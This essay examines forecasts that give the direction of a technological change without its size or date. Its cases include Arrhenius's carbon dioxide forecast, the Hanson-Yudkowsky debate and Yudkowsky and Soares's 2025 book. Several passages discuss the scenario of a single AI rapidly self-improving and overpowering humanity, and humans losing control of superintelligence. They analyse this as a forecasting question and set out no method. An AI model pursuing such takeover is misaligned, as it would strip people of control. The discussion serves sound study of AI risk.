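# Forecasting the direction of technological change without its size or date

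## Direction, size and date: the parts of a forecast

A technological forecast is a claim about what a technology will become able to do or how it will affect the world around it. Many forecasts include figures, such as a price in 2035 or a year of arrival. A directional forecast claims only that something will happen, or that the technology will raise some quantity rather than lower it, without giving a size or date. Forecasters tend to rely on direction when a technology is too new for anyone to have reliable figures. Some think a direction alone is too vague to be wrong, while others think it is often the only part of a forecast that anyone has good reason to believe.

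An early forecast about industry and climate shows how much the parts of a forecast can differ in accuracy. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, made the first calculation of how much carbon dioxide, which chemists then called carbonic acid, warms the ground. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the heat that the ground sends back towards space. Arrhenius used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the moon to work out how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb. He then computed the change in temperature, by latitude and season, for five different amounts of carbon dioxide. He also allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which adds further warming. The historian Elisabeth Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, cites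 an estimate that the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 separate calculations.

Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 5 °C near the equator and about 6 °C in the far north. The *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gives a current best estimate of 3 °C, with a narrower range than in the panel's previous report. Arrhenius was right about the direction, but his figures were up to twice the current estimate. He had warned that his figure for a doubling was an extrapolation beyond the data, and that his method probably made the figures for higher concentrations a little too high.

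The date was much further off. In a passage in the 1896 paper, the geologist Arvid Högbom estimated that a year's coal burning released about a thousandth of the carbon dioxide already in the air, and that the weathering of rocks roughly cancelled it. Arrhenius suggested a time for the warming in a popular lecture in Stockholm that February, but accounts of what he said differ. According to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, he expected a doubling in perhaps three thousand years at the 1896 rate of burning. Crawford gives three thousand years for a planet without oceans and five hundred for one with them. Neither version fits his own inputs. He assumed that the sea would absorb five sixths of the added gas, so each year's coal would add one part in six thousand to the carbon dioxide in the air. At that rate, a doubling would take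 six thousand years. Three thousand years would bring a rise of 50%, for which his table gives the 3 to 4 °C of warming that Crawford reports from the lecture.

Carbon dioxide rose far faster than Arrhenius had assumed. According to All Our Yesterdays' *December 11, 1895* (2022), an entry on a climate history blog, the air held 295 parts per million in 1895 and about 419 in late 2022. That 42% rise took 127 years, while Arrhenius's assumptions imply about 2,500, so he was wrong by a factor of about twenty. By the time of his popular book of 1908, coal burning had grown considerably, and he revised his forecast to put the warming within a few centuries. He also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4 °C of warming. His revised timing was still too slow, since AIP now considers a doubling possible as early as the late 21st century.

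The reason for the uneven record is easiest to see in symbols. Arrhenius noticed that when carbon dioxide grows by equal ratios, temperature grows by roughly equal steps. In modern notation,

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where ΔT is the warming, C₀ the starting concentration and C the concentration at some later time. S is the climate sensitivity, which Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, describes as the warming to expect, once the climate has settled, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The sign of S is the direction of the forecast, its magnitude is the size, and the path of C through time supplies the date. Each of these rested on different evidence. Laboratory work had already shown that the gas absorbs heat, and that was most of what the sign required. The magnitude depended on indirect measurements of moonlight. The path of C depended on how much coal people would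 burn over the coming centuries, about which Arrhenius had no theory at all, and he simply held the rate constant.

Arrhenius's own numbers give a warming of less than 0.2 °C for 2022. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, applied to the actual increase in carbon dioxide, gives about 1.5 °C in the long run. Someone who kept only the direction of Arrhenius's forecast would have been less misled about the present century than someone who took his figures at face value.

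This is a single case, chosen in hindsight, and the direction was not obvious at the time. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which cutting the carbon dioxide in a tube by a third made almost no difference to the heat that passed through. He concluded that more of the gas in the air would have a negligible effect, and most of the few scientists who cared about the question agreed. As late as 1951 a standard American handbook of meteorology described the theory as abandoned. Ångström had mistakenly treated the atmosphere as one slab. The planet's temperature depends on the thin upper layers from which heat escapes to space, and more carbon dioxide there matters even where the lower air already absorbs all it can. Experts rejected the direction of the forecast for half a century, though it now looks like the safest part. Those who accepted the mechanism agreed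 on the direction but differed widely on the size. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4 °C of warming, and in 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar calculated 2 °C.

A forecast can also get the direction of one quantity right and another wrong. Arrhenius correctly predicted that temperatures would rise, but he wrongly inferred that human welfare would improve because later generations would enjoy a warmer climate. The IPCC finds that human-caused warming is already affecting many weather and climate extremes in every region of the world.

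### What a forecast can specify

The parts of a forecast that the Arrhenius case separates are common to forecasts in general. The most basic is occurrence, or whether the thing happens at all, which Ångström and Arrhenius disagreed about. The others are direction (whether some quantity goes up or down as a result), size (how far it moves) and date (how soon). A forecast can also give the order of two events without dating either, for instance that robots will take over warehouse work before they take over plumbing. This is an ordering claim, and it can turn out true or false even if both events arrive decades later than everyone thought.

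Forecasters can give almost any of these parts without the others. Climate sensitivity has a size but no date, since a doubling of carbon dioxide brings 3 °C of warming whenever it happens. "Solar panels will be cheaper by 2035" has a direction and a date but no size. In 1856 the American amateur scientist Eunice Foote measured how sunlight heated a glass tube of carbon dioxide, and suggested that the planet would have been warmer in any period when the air held more of the gas. She gave only a direction, and Arrhenius estimated the size of the effect forty years later.

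A dated forecast gives a year for an event, or a probability distribution over years. A precise model takes numerical inputs and returns a number, a date, or a distribution over either. Arrhenius's calculation was a precise model in this sense, whether or not it was accurate.

A probability measures how confident the forecaster is in a forecast's direction, size or date, and is separate from all three. "There is a 90% chance that progress in this field speeds up" is still a directional forecast, because the 90% doesn't specify how much progress will speed up or when. Directional forecasts can therefore include numbers, although people often describe them as forecasts without numbers. A forecaster may be 55% or 99% sure of a direction, and the difference matters a lot to anyone acting on the forecast. A forecast can also give a size and a date without a probability, as in "the price will be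 $40 in 2035."

### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Directional forecasts are often called "qualitative", which is confusing because the word has at least three uses. It can describe a coarse outcome, such as "warmer" or "fewer jobs". It can describe a probability given in words, such as "likely", which could mean 60% or 95%. It can also describe a method that relies on the judgement of a person or panel instead of a formal model.

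A forecast can be exact in its outcome, date, probability or method without being exact in the others. Foote reached a coarse conclusion by measuring temperatures in a tube. A few years later the Irish physicist John Tyndall measured the absorption of heat by many gases in the laboratory. He argued that small changes in the make-up of the air could have produced all the past changes of climate that geologists had found, with, as Crawford quotes him, "the extent alone of the operation remaining doubtful". His instruments were among the best of the day, but his conclusion did not include the size of the effect. An expert who answers "2045" when a survey asks when some machine will arrive gives an exact date, but may have used only judgement and done no calculation. The forecast "It is very likely that sales will pass ten million by 2030" gives an exact outcome and date but expresses the probability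 in words.

This report is about forecasts of coarse outcomes, which specify the direction of a change but not its size or date. Whether forecasters should use verbal probabilities, and whether judgement beats formulas, are old questions with their own literatures, and an objection to either practice is not necessarily an objection to forecasting a direction. A critic may fairly complain that "likely" could mean anything, for example, but the forecaster can fix that by saying "80%" without making the outcome any more specific.

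### Two ways to estimate, and what each needs

Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. They could add up the time for each step. Removing the old units takes a week, plumbing and wiring two, the cabinets three and the tiling another two, for a total of eight weeks. This is the inside view, which reasons from the causes and details of the particular case. They could instead ignore the details and ask the neighbours. Ten households in the building have replaced their kitchens, and the typical job took fourteen weeks. Forecasting a case from the outcomes of similar past cases is called the outside view.

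*Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the distinction the same way. Its example, designing a school curriculum, comes from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The entry also notes that writers have stretched the terms to cover other contrasts, such as one's own reasoning versus other people's opinions, and that some would therefore prefer to drop them. The terms have their original meaning here.

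The ten households are the reference class, the set of past cases that the outside view uses. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in general, before anyone considers this particular kitchen. If eight of the ten households ran past their builder's estimate, the base rate of overruns is 80%. The couple might have got a different figure if they had used every kitchen their own builder has fitted, or every renovation in the city, and they can't determine from the data which class is right.

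Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster has stated, across his whole record, match how often the events happened. A builder who says he is 90% sure of finishing each of a hundred jobs on time is well calibrated if about ninety finish on time and badly calibrated if sixty do. Directional forecasts can be checked this way as well as any others, given enough of them. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all jobs run late, a builder who says "50%" about every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which jobs will be late.

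Either view can give a date or just a direction. From the neighbours' experience, the couple might forecast that the job will take fourteen weeks, or only that it will take longer than the builder says. If they go through the details instead and the builder finds a rotten floor under the old cabinets, they know that the job will take longer before anyone can say how much longer.

### "Transformative" and "unprecedented"

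The forecasts that cause the most argument concern technologies that people call transformative and unprecedented. Only the lack of precedent makes these technologies hard to forecast. A technological change is transformative when it alters how a whole economy or society works, as farming and steam power did. It is unprecedented when no earlier case resembles it in the respects that matter to the forecast. A change can have either property without the other. A bridge with a longer span than any before it may raise new engineering problems without transforming society. A country that industrialises today is transformed, but forecasters can draw on dozens of earlier cases.

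The outside view is of little use without past cases, as a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. If k out of n past cases turned out a certain way, and the forecaster began with no reason to favour any underlying frequency over another, the chance that the next case turns out that way is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Eight overruns in ten kitchens give 75%, and most of that figure comes from the kitchens. With no past cases the rule gives one half, which comes entirely from the starting assumption. A forecaster who accepts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as precedents for some new technology has only two cases, so about half of the estimate still comes from the starting assumption.

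Whether something is unprecedented usually depends on how it is described, though, so the choice of reference class matters here too. Large swings in carbon dioxide had probably happened before, over geological time, and Arrhenius mainly wanted to know whether they explained the ice ages. But no earlier industry had burned coal by the hundred million tons. Many of the scientists who dismissed him, and later Callendar, believed that nature keeps itself in balance, and that the oceans and plants would absorb this disturbance as they had absorbed earlier ones. AIP judges that Callendar's critics "were reasoning well enough" with the evidence they had, and natural causes do seem to account for most of the warming before 1940. But the record of stability they trusted came from before industry burned coal on that scale.

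A forecaster can reason from causes but risks building a detailed model on inputs nobody knows, as Arrhenius did with coal. One proposed compromise, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the weak inside view, is to reason from causes but draw only loose conclusions, often no more than a direction.

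## The argument for forecasting direction alone, and Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky introduced the weak inside view in November 2008, during a long blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They were debating whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would suddenly overpower everyone else, which they called "foom". The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). At a meeting in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to produce numbers. He explained why he did without them in a post called "The Weak Inside View", and admitted there that he had partly found his reasons after reaching the conclusion.

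He had made numerical forecasts when he was younger. Like the roboticist Hans Moravec, he extrapolated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year when computers would match the human brain's processing power. He stopped when he realised that an AI that worked differently from the brain might need a very different amount of computing power, which would also depend on how clever its designers were.

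His argument for forecasting only direction has four steps. When every part of a system behaves predictably, people can calculate the outcome exactly, even if nobody has built such a system before. When a case has much the same causes as many earlier ones, their outcomes are a better guide than trying to think the case through. When the underlying causes change, the earlier outcomes stop being a guide. Forecasters must then reason from the new causes, which supports only loose conclusions, and only on questions where the reasons strongly favor one answer. Hanson answered each step, though he did not reject them all outright.

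### Where calculation and past cases work

Engineers plotted the course of the first moon rocket before launch. They had no earlier moon rockets to compare it with, but they knew how each part would behave. Yudkowsky calls this kind of prediction the strong inside view.

Hanson agreed that mathematics can do better than fitting trends, but he didn't think calculation was a separate way of thinking. A moon-rocket calculation and a comparison with past economies both rely on what he calls abstractions, descriptions that keep a few details and drop the rest. For Hanson, the issue is how useful each abstraction is for the purpose at hand. His example is a hammer, whose length, head mass and recoil energy are enough to work out the energy of a blow, while deciding whether it would look good on a wall requires its texture and colour.

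Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in *The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue between Plato and an invented sceptic named Phaecrinon. Phaecrinon argues that engineers take the inside view with great success, citing the first Moon landing, which had no precedent. Plato replies that people trust engineers' calculations because so many earlier ones came out right. This is a good reply, and it counts against the weak inside view, which has no such record. Phaecrinon concedes that engineers can build a working prototype only because they understand its parts very precisely.

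Yudkowsky (2010) accepts the outside view for familiar tasks. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. One group wrote detailed plans of where, when and how they would shop, and expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group gave only a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning made the forecasts worse. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. They already had the information they needed, because when the researchers asked them about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

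Hanson thought comparisons could be useful for much more than shopping and homework. He argued that economists who study growth and innovation have abstractions that thousands of researchers have tested over decades, and that in those terms the rise of humans, of farming and of industry all resemble the coming of machine minds. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who puts such different events into one category has nearly assumed the conclusion already. In his example, one person predicts that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died. Another has never seen anyone drink it, but predicts the same thing from what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. Even the first person needs some idea of how poisons work to know that Socrates belongs with other humans for this purpose and not with, say, other Athenians. Yudkowsky concluded that people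 who take the outside view have often already done some unstated causal reasoning when choosing which cases to compare.

### When the causes change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws graphs of Moore's law that run well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that Moore's law depends on human engineers, who think at a human pace. Once much faster minds design the chips, there is no particular reason for the old rate to continue, because the process that produced it no longer exists. He did not object to extending the line from 2008 to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would be doing the work.

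Hanson challenged this step mainly by citing a series of growth modes, his term for long periods in which something grew at a roughly steady rate until a much faster mode appeared. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's figures, brain size grew in the first mode, the number of people in the second, and total economic output in the most recent.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
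|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | around 1730 | 58 years at first, later 15 | about 15 times at first, later 57 |

Hanson suggested that another transition was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month. If he is right, forecasters can quantify a change that has no close precedent, even without a theory of what causes such changes.

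The predicted doubling time depends heavily on how one reads the table. Dividing today's 15 years by the three speed-ups of about 150, 270 and 57 gives doubling times of roughly five weeks, three weeks and fourteen weeks. If one should instead use industry's starting rate, the last speed-up was only 15 times, and repeating it would give a doubling time of about a year. Hanson used his own statistics of the series, so these crude ratios need not match his range, but three speed-ups measured on different quantities can't predict the next one very precisely.

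Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of speed-ups failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between 1/4 and 1/2, which he described as one or two bits of surprise. An event given probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise when it happens, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and a one-in-four event carries two. Hanson was therefore 50% to 75% confident that the pattern would roughly hold. Laplace's rule gives a similar answer. If the first speed-up set the pattern and the next two repeated it, the chance of another repeat is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%.

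If the economy goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month, its growth speeds up by a factor of 180, and if it doubles every week, by nearly 800. Hanson's numerical forecast therefore includes the directional one, that things will speed up. He and Yudkowsky agreed on that, but disagreed about whether the past supports anything more exact and about who would gain. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky would give it more than 10%.

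### Engineers who think a million times faster

To illustrate the difference between a direction and a size, Yudkowsky wrote that his theory might let him say "Things should speed up here" but not "The doubling time of this exponential should be cut in half."

He then gave a case in which he thought the direction was beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that better-designed minds, running a million times faster than human brains, replace the human engineers behind Moore's law. They would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Yudkowsky predicted that technological progress would speed up, but not by how much, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down. He did not assume that growth would stay exponential, since computing power might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and then stop growing.

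We can't infer how much progress would speed up if engineers thought faster, because they also wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make parts. Faster thinking shortens those waits by some unknown amount, perhaps very little. Progress might speed up tenfold or ten-thousandfold. But it is hard to think of a reason why the same engineers would get less done because they think faster. This asymmetry is what Yudkowsky means by "lopsided support".

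Yudkowsky's forecast was conditional, since he assumed that the fast minds existed and predicted what would follow. Hanson asked for the analysis he thought was missing, which was the one that led Yudkowsky to expect hand-written AI within a few decades, in the form of one machine that could suddenly take over the world. Neither expectation follows from the example of the fast engineers. By 2010 Yudkowsky was using "Eventually, some AI will go FOOM" as an example of a weak, qualitative prediction, meaning that one AI would improve itself locally without the wider economy accelerating with it. The prediction is directional because it has no size or date, but it is far more specific than "progress will speed up." A forecaster can have overwhelming support for the claim that progress will speed up and still have hardly any for the claim that one AI will go FOOM.

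Hanson's general complaint was that Yudkowsky had invented his own analytical tools. Yudkowsky reasoned about "optimization", meaning a search through possibilities for ones that score well on some standard, as evolution does with organisms and engineers do with designs. Hanson wrote that few other analysts had adopted the idea and nobody had shown that it worked on a range of past events, so the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that the intelligence explosion was not his own idea, since the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed it and many AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson accepted this but said earlier accounts were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with what economists expect of an argument about growth.

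Hanson also gave a historical case in which a plausible story about causes would have misled people. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood what computers would become long before most people did, and he had a skilled team working on tools that improved each other. Hanson asked what odds someone at the time should have given to such a team taking over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big insights, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

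Yudkowsky was flabbergasted that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI. He thought Engelbart's team failed where human brains had succeeded because its output did too little to increase its ability to produce more. That may well be right, but the strength of a feedback is a quantity, and whether an AI's feedback would be strong enough is hard to settle by loose, qualitative reasoning. The engineers example avoids this problem because any increase in thinking speed pushes in the same direction.

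### Counting forecasts of unprecedented events

If reasoning from causes needs a record, someone could try to compile one, and Hanson had suggested something close to this in October 2005 on a mailing list about future technology. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had argued that an outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated draws from the same barrel, that no past event was similar enough to the arrival of AI, and that anyone who put a date on it was "screwed". Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need cases that alike. He proposed collecting every prediction of an event that its forecaster had called unlike anything before, and counting how many of the events happened and how long they took. He argued that these figures alone would give a useful estimate of whether and when the next such event would happen, and that researchers could then refine the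 estimate by considering other features of each prediction.

This proposal is ingenious because it treats the claim that a case has no precedent as something the case shares with many others. Yudkowsky thought it was rigged. He wrote that anyone who picks that class already has a good idea of what the data will show, and asked why Hanson hadn't picked all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. Hanson also couldn't look the cases up anywhere, so he would have to decide what counted, and someone who expects such predictions to fail will more easily remember the ones that failed. For Yudkowsky, a real outside view is one where you can open a statistical paper and find out what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

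The bias he described is real, but it doesn't rule out the count. A researcher could write down the rules for inclusion before looking at any outcomes, take every prediction from a complete source such as fifty years of one magazine, and have people unfamiliar with the dispute sort them. Relevance is a harder problem. The class would include religious prophecies and perpetual-motion machines, and their failure is weak evidence against a forecast based on a well-understood mechanism. The count would still be useful as a base rate, because it would indicate how good an argument has to be before anyone should believe it.

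By 2010, participants in the debate had proposed three rival reference classes for AI. The blogger taw put the idea of an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, for which he claimed a success rate of 0%. Hanson used his growth modes. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick one, he would choose changes in the nature of optimization, which also include the origin of life and the beginning of human design. The first class implies that nothing much will happen, the second that the whole economy will accelerate, and the third that a single AI will race ahead. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and pointed out that, whatever happens, one of the players can say afterwards that it was similar to his examples and dissimilar to everyone else's.

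A commenter under his post, evidently Hanson, accepted that inside and outside views differ only in degree. The commenter wrote that outside views use surface features that many people already know to be informative, while inside views use internal features and longer chains of inference. He proposed examining the track record of each abstraction, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", when other people had used it.

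Two sceptics had already asked for such a record the year before. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009) started a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, where Yudkowsky replied to taw with a link to "The Weak Inside View". In a comment, taw asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view does considerably better than chance when neither exact calculation nor the outside view is available, and said he strongly doubted that it does. Hanson agreed that they needed data. He wanted a list of topics and dates, with what each style of analysis would have predicted at the time and who now appears to have been right. He was "pretty skeptical" of the weak inside view but said he would defer to systematic data, and acknowledged that this meant judging it by an outside view.

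The post that Yudkowsky linked to contains no such data. In it, he wondered how often causal reasoning beats trends when causes change and the two conflict, and he could not think of a historical case. He came close to one the next day, in a post about the origin of life. No trend in the lifeless universe pointed to molecules that copy themselves, so only someone who reasoned about causes could have predicted what was coming. But Yudkowsky doubted that he would have predicted it himself. He might have noticed that copying was a new and important process and still expected it to fill one tidal pool and stop.

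The dispute over carbon dioxide is better documented, but Arrhenius and Ångström both reasoned from causes, and only Arrhenius got the direction right. A fair assessment of the weak inside view's record would have to count both men.

### Who decides that the support is lopsided?

The weak inside view applies only where the support is lopsided, so a forecaster has to recognise when it is. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Phaecrinon gives a sign that an outsider could check for each of the other situations. Exact calculation works in fields where people routinely predict results with great precision. The outside view works where people have done the same sort of task many times, can't predict the result precisely, and are usually too optimistic. Reasoning by similarity breaks down when people can't agree on what is similar to what. Phaecrinon offers no such sign for lopsided support, and admits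 that it is a strain even to pick out these cases correctly. In practice the forecaster decides whether the support is lopsided, and he usually already believes the conclusion.

Several arguments for a direction can easily be one argument in different words. Suppose a forecaster has ten considerations, each favouring a speed-up by two to one. If they are independent, the odds multiply to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. If all ten depend on the same assumption, the odds may be no better than two to one. The list is equally long either way, and the forecaster is badly placed to notice the overlap. The list also probably omits considerations that he failed to think of, such as the upper layers of the air in Ångström's case.

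Phaecrinon's best defence is that people who reason from causes can at least argue productively. They can ask whether a particular mechanism works as claimed and perhaps test it, whereas two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to continue the argument. But Yudkowsky gives the final reply to Plato, who says that people who reason from causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly".

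Still, agreement between people who disagree about nearly everything else is probably the best available check. Hanson and Yudkowsky used different methods and pictured different futures, but both expected growth to speed up. Their estimates of how likely a single AI was to take over differed by at least a factor of ten. By this test, support in 2008 looked lopsided for a speed-up but not for a sudden takeover, however strong the case for a takeover seemed to Yudkowsky. The test is far from perfect, since most of the experts who dismissed Arrhenius also agreed with each other, but it doesn't leave the decision to the forecaster alone.

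### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". In 2008 Yudkowsky had sorted whole problems by the method that suits them, but here he and Soares sort the questions one might ask about a single technology, some of which may be easy to answer while others are hopeless.

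*Book Review*, an online review, quotes at length from the book's introduction, including its main example of a fairly easy call, which is predicting that someone will eventually do a thing that looks possible under the laws of physics. According to the book, predicting exactly when has proved much harder, and it makes no claim about whether humanity has ten years left. It also describes the route to a technology as harder to predict than the endpoint.

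Physical possibility isn't enough to make a forecast an easy call, because people don't do many of the things that physics permits. Somebody also has to want the technology and be able to pay for it. Yudkowsky's own case for expecting AGI eventually is partly that the human brain shows general intelligence is possible, and partly that people keep trying to build AGI and keep making progress.

The book also gives the example of a lottery ticket. Nobody can say which numbers will come up, but anyone who buys a ticket can be nearly certain of losing, so an outcome can be predictable when its details are not. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, singles out the passage as one of the book's strong points. However, losing is easy to predict because the odds follow from the lottery's rules and millions of earlier buyers have lost. A forecaster who reasons about something new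 has neither advantage, so the example doesn't show that he can be as confident.

The book's main forecast is about what would happen if someone soon built superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is easy to predict too. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect humanity to lose control by default, and the book's title gives the result, that everyone dies. Like the forecast about fast engineers, this one is conditional and has no date, but it needs much more argument, and readers do not agree that it is easy. *Book Review* accepts most of the reasoning but would put "probably" before "dies". A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its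 makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

The two reviewers disagree about the structure of the argument as much as about the evidence. If the conclusion requires the answers to all three questions to go one way, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the conclusion has a 51% chance of being true, which is too low to make it an easy call. *Book Review* describes the outcome as heavily overdetermined, meaning that many different routes lead to it. If so, doubts about any one route hardly matter. The engineers example doesn't require a choice between these views, because its conclusion takes one short step.

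Even when a forecaster is sure that a danger is growing, he may have no way to date it. In 2021 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke that he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, according to which the IQ that a person needs to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Let M be the IQ needed today and S the IQ of the cleverest person who would try. The number of years until the danger arrives is then

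T = 1.5 × (M − S)

The law gives the 1.5, but M is unknown. If S is 160 and M is 180, the world has 30 years, and if M is 220, it has 90. Each point of error in M moves the date by 18 months. Nobody has destroyed the Earth so far, but this shows at most that M has been above S, not how far above.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who knew this law to be true would know they had a serious problem, but couldn't tell when it would become an emergency until it already had. But even knowing that the problem is serious requires some idea of the starting point, M. If M were 2,000, the danger would be more than 2,700 years away, and people could reasonably leave it to their descendants. A forecaster who knows the direction, and even the exact rate, still needs a rough upper limit on M before calling the problem urgent.

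## When theory fixes the direction of a change but not its size

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt forecasts of technology. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict this growth scientifically, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who worked out next century's physics now would have discovered it this century. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

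In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. By the time the man has described the rim, the spokes and the axle, he has invented the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention.

Popper's argument rules out forecasts that state the content of a future discovery. It also undermines most forecast dates for technologies that still depend on such a discovery, since nobody knows how long it takes to find an idea they can't yet describe. But Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, which he thought economists could make and test. A forecaster can also predict the effects of an invention without knowing how to make it. A Stone Age trader with no idea of the wheel could have predicted that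 anything that made loads easier to move would increase trade between valleys.

A forecast of direction can still fail, because a later discovery can reverse the change. In the 1880s it was reasonable to expect that growing cities would need more horses, and for a while they did. The forecast was sound only as long as nothing replaced the horse, and Popper's argument implies that nobody could have been sure of that.

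### Patterns and lower bounds

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that in some fields science can forecast at most the direction of a change. Prices and wages depend on facts scattered among everyone who buys and sells, and no observer can collect them all. Averages aren't enough, because the outcome also depends on how the people and firms are connected. Hayek compared this to predicting the course of a ball game between players of about equal skill, which would require facts such as each player's state of attention.

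Theory can still support what Hayek called pattern prediction, which means predicting the kind of outcome a complex system will show without predicting the particular outcome. He valued algebra because it can describe a pattern when nobody knows the numbers. An economist who knew every value in a market's equations could calculate all its prices, but Hayek quoted Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of the theory behind those equations, who had called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could get all the data.

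Hayek's example was unemployment. He believed that it came from a mismatch between what people wanted to buy and where labour was employed, which nobody could measure because nobody knew what the right wages would be. He thought his colleagues had preferred a false theory, that total spending determines employment, because they had statistics for it. He forecast that high unemployment was bound to return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating, but gave no figure or date. In the United States, unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, as inflation fell sharply. This fits his forecast but is weak evidence for his theory, because many economists who rejected his explanation also expected unemployment to rise when central banks fought inflation.

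Hayek's argument assumes that the theory is complete and only the data are missing. Scott Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that the theory may have gaps too. Scheall ranks predictions from 0, for one that excludes nothing, to 1, for one that excludes every outcome but one. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, which falls between the two. If the theory also lacks some of the variables that matter, it describes only part of the pattern, and if it lacks too many, it describes nothing of interest. Scheall finds this problem implicit in Hayek's writing, for instance where Hayek complains that John Maynard Keynes had written a treatise on money without a theory of capital.

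An omitted variable can reverse a directional forecast, as it did for Ångström, rather than just leave a gap in it. A forecaster knows which data he lacks, but he may have no idea that his theory is incomplete.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler studied devices that well-tested physical laws allow but that nobody has the tools to make. He called this exploratory engineering, and his main example of it is *Nanosystems* (1992), a study of machines built to atomic precision. The engineer leaves wide margins for error in each design. If the calculations are right, they give a lower bound on what is possible, since someone may later find a better design. Drexler analysed a computer made of sliding molecular rods because its mechanics were easy to calculate, although he expected electronic computers to be faster.

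Spaceflight is a good historical case. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass after the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.3 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket has to weigh roughly 8.3 times as much at launch as when it is empty. That is difficult but feasible, particularly if the rocket drops its empty stages. Nobody could have used the equation to predict when a rocket would reach orbit. The first satellite went up 54 years after his proposal, on a rocket that burned kerosene.

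Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applied the same reasoning to the speed of thought. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation gives off around a million times more heat than the physical minimum. He inferred that thinking could run at least a million times faster, the figure he used in his example of the fast engineers.

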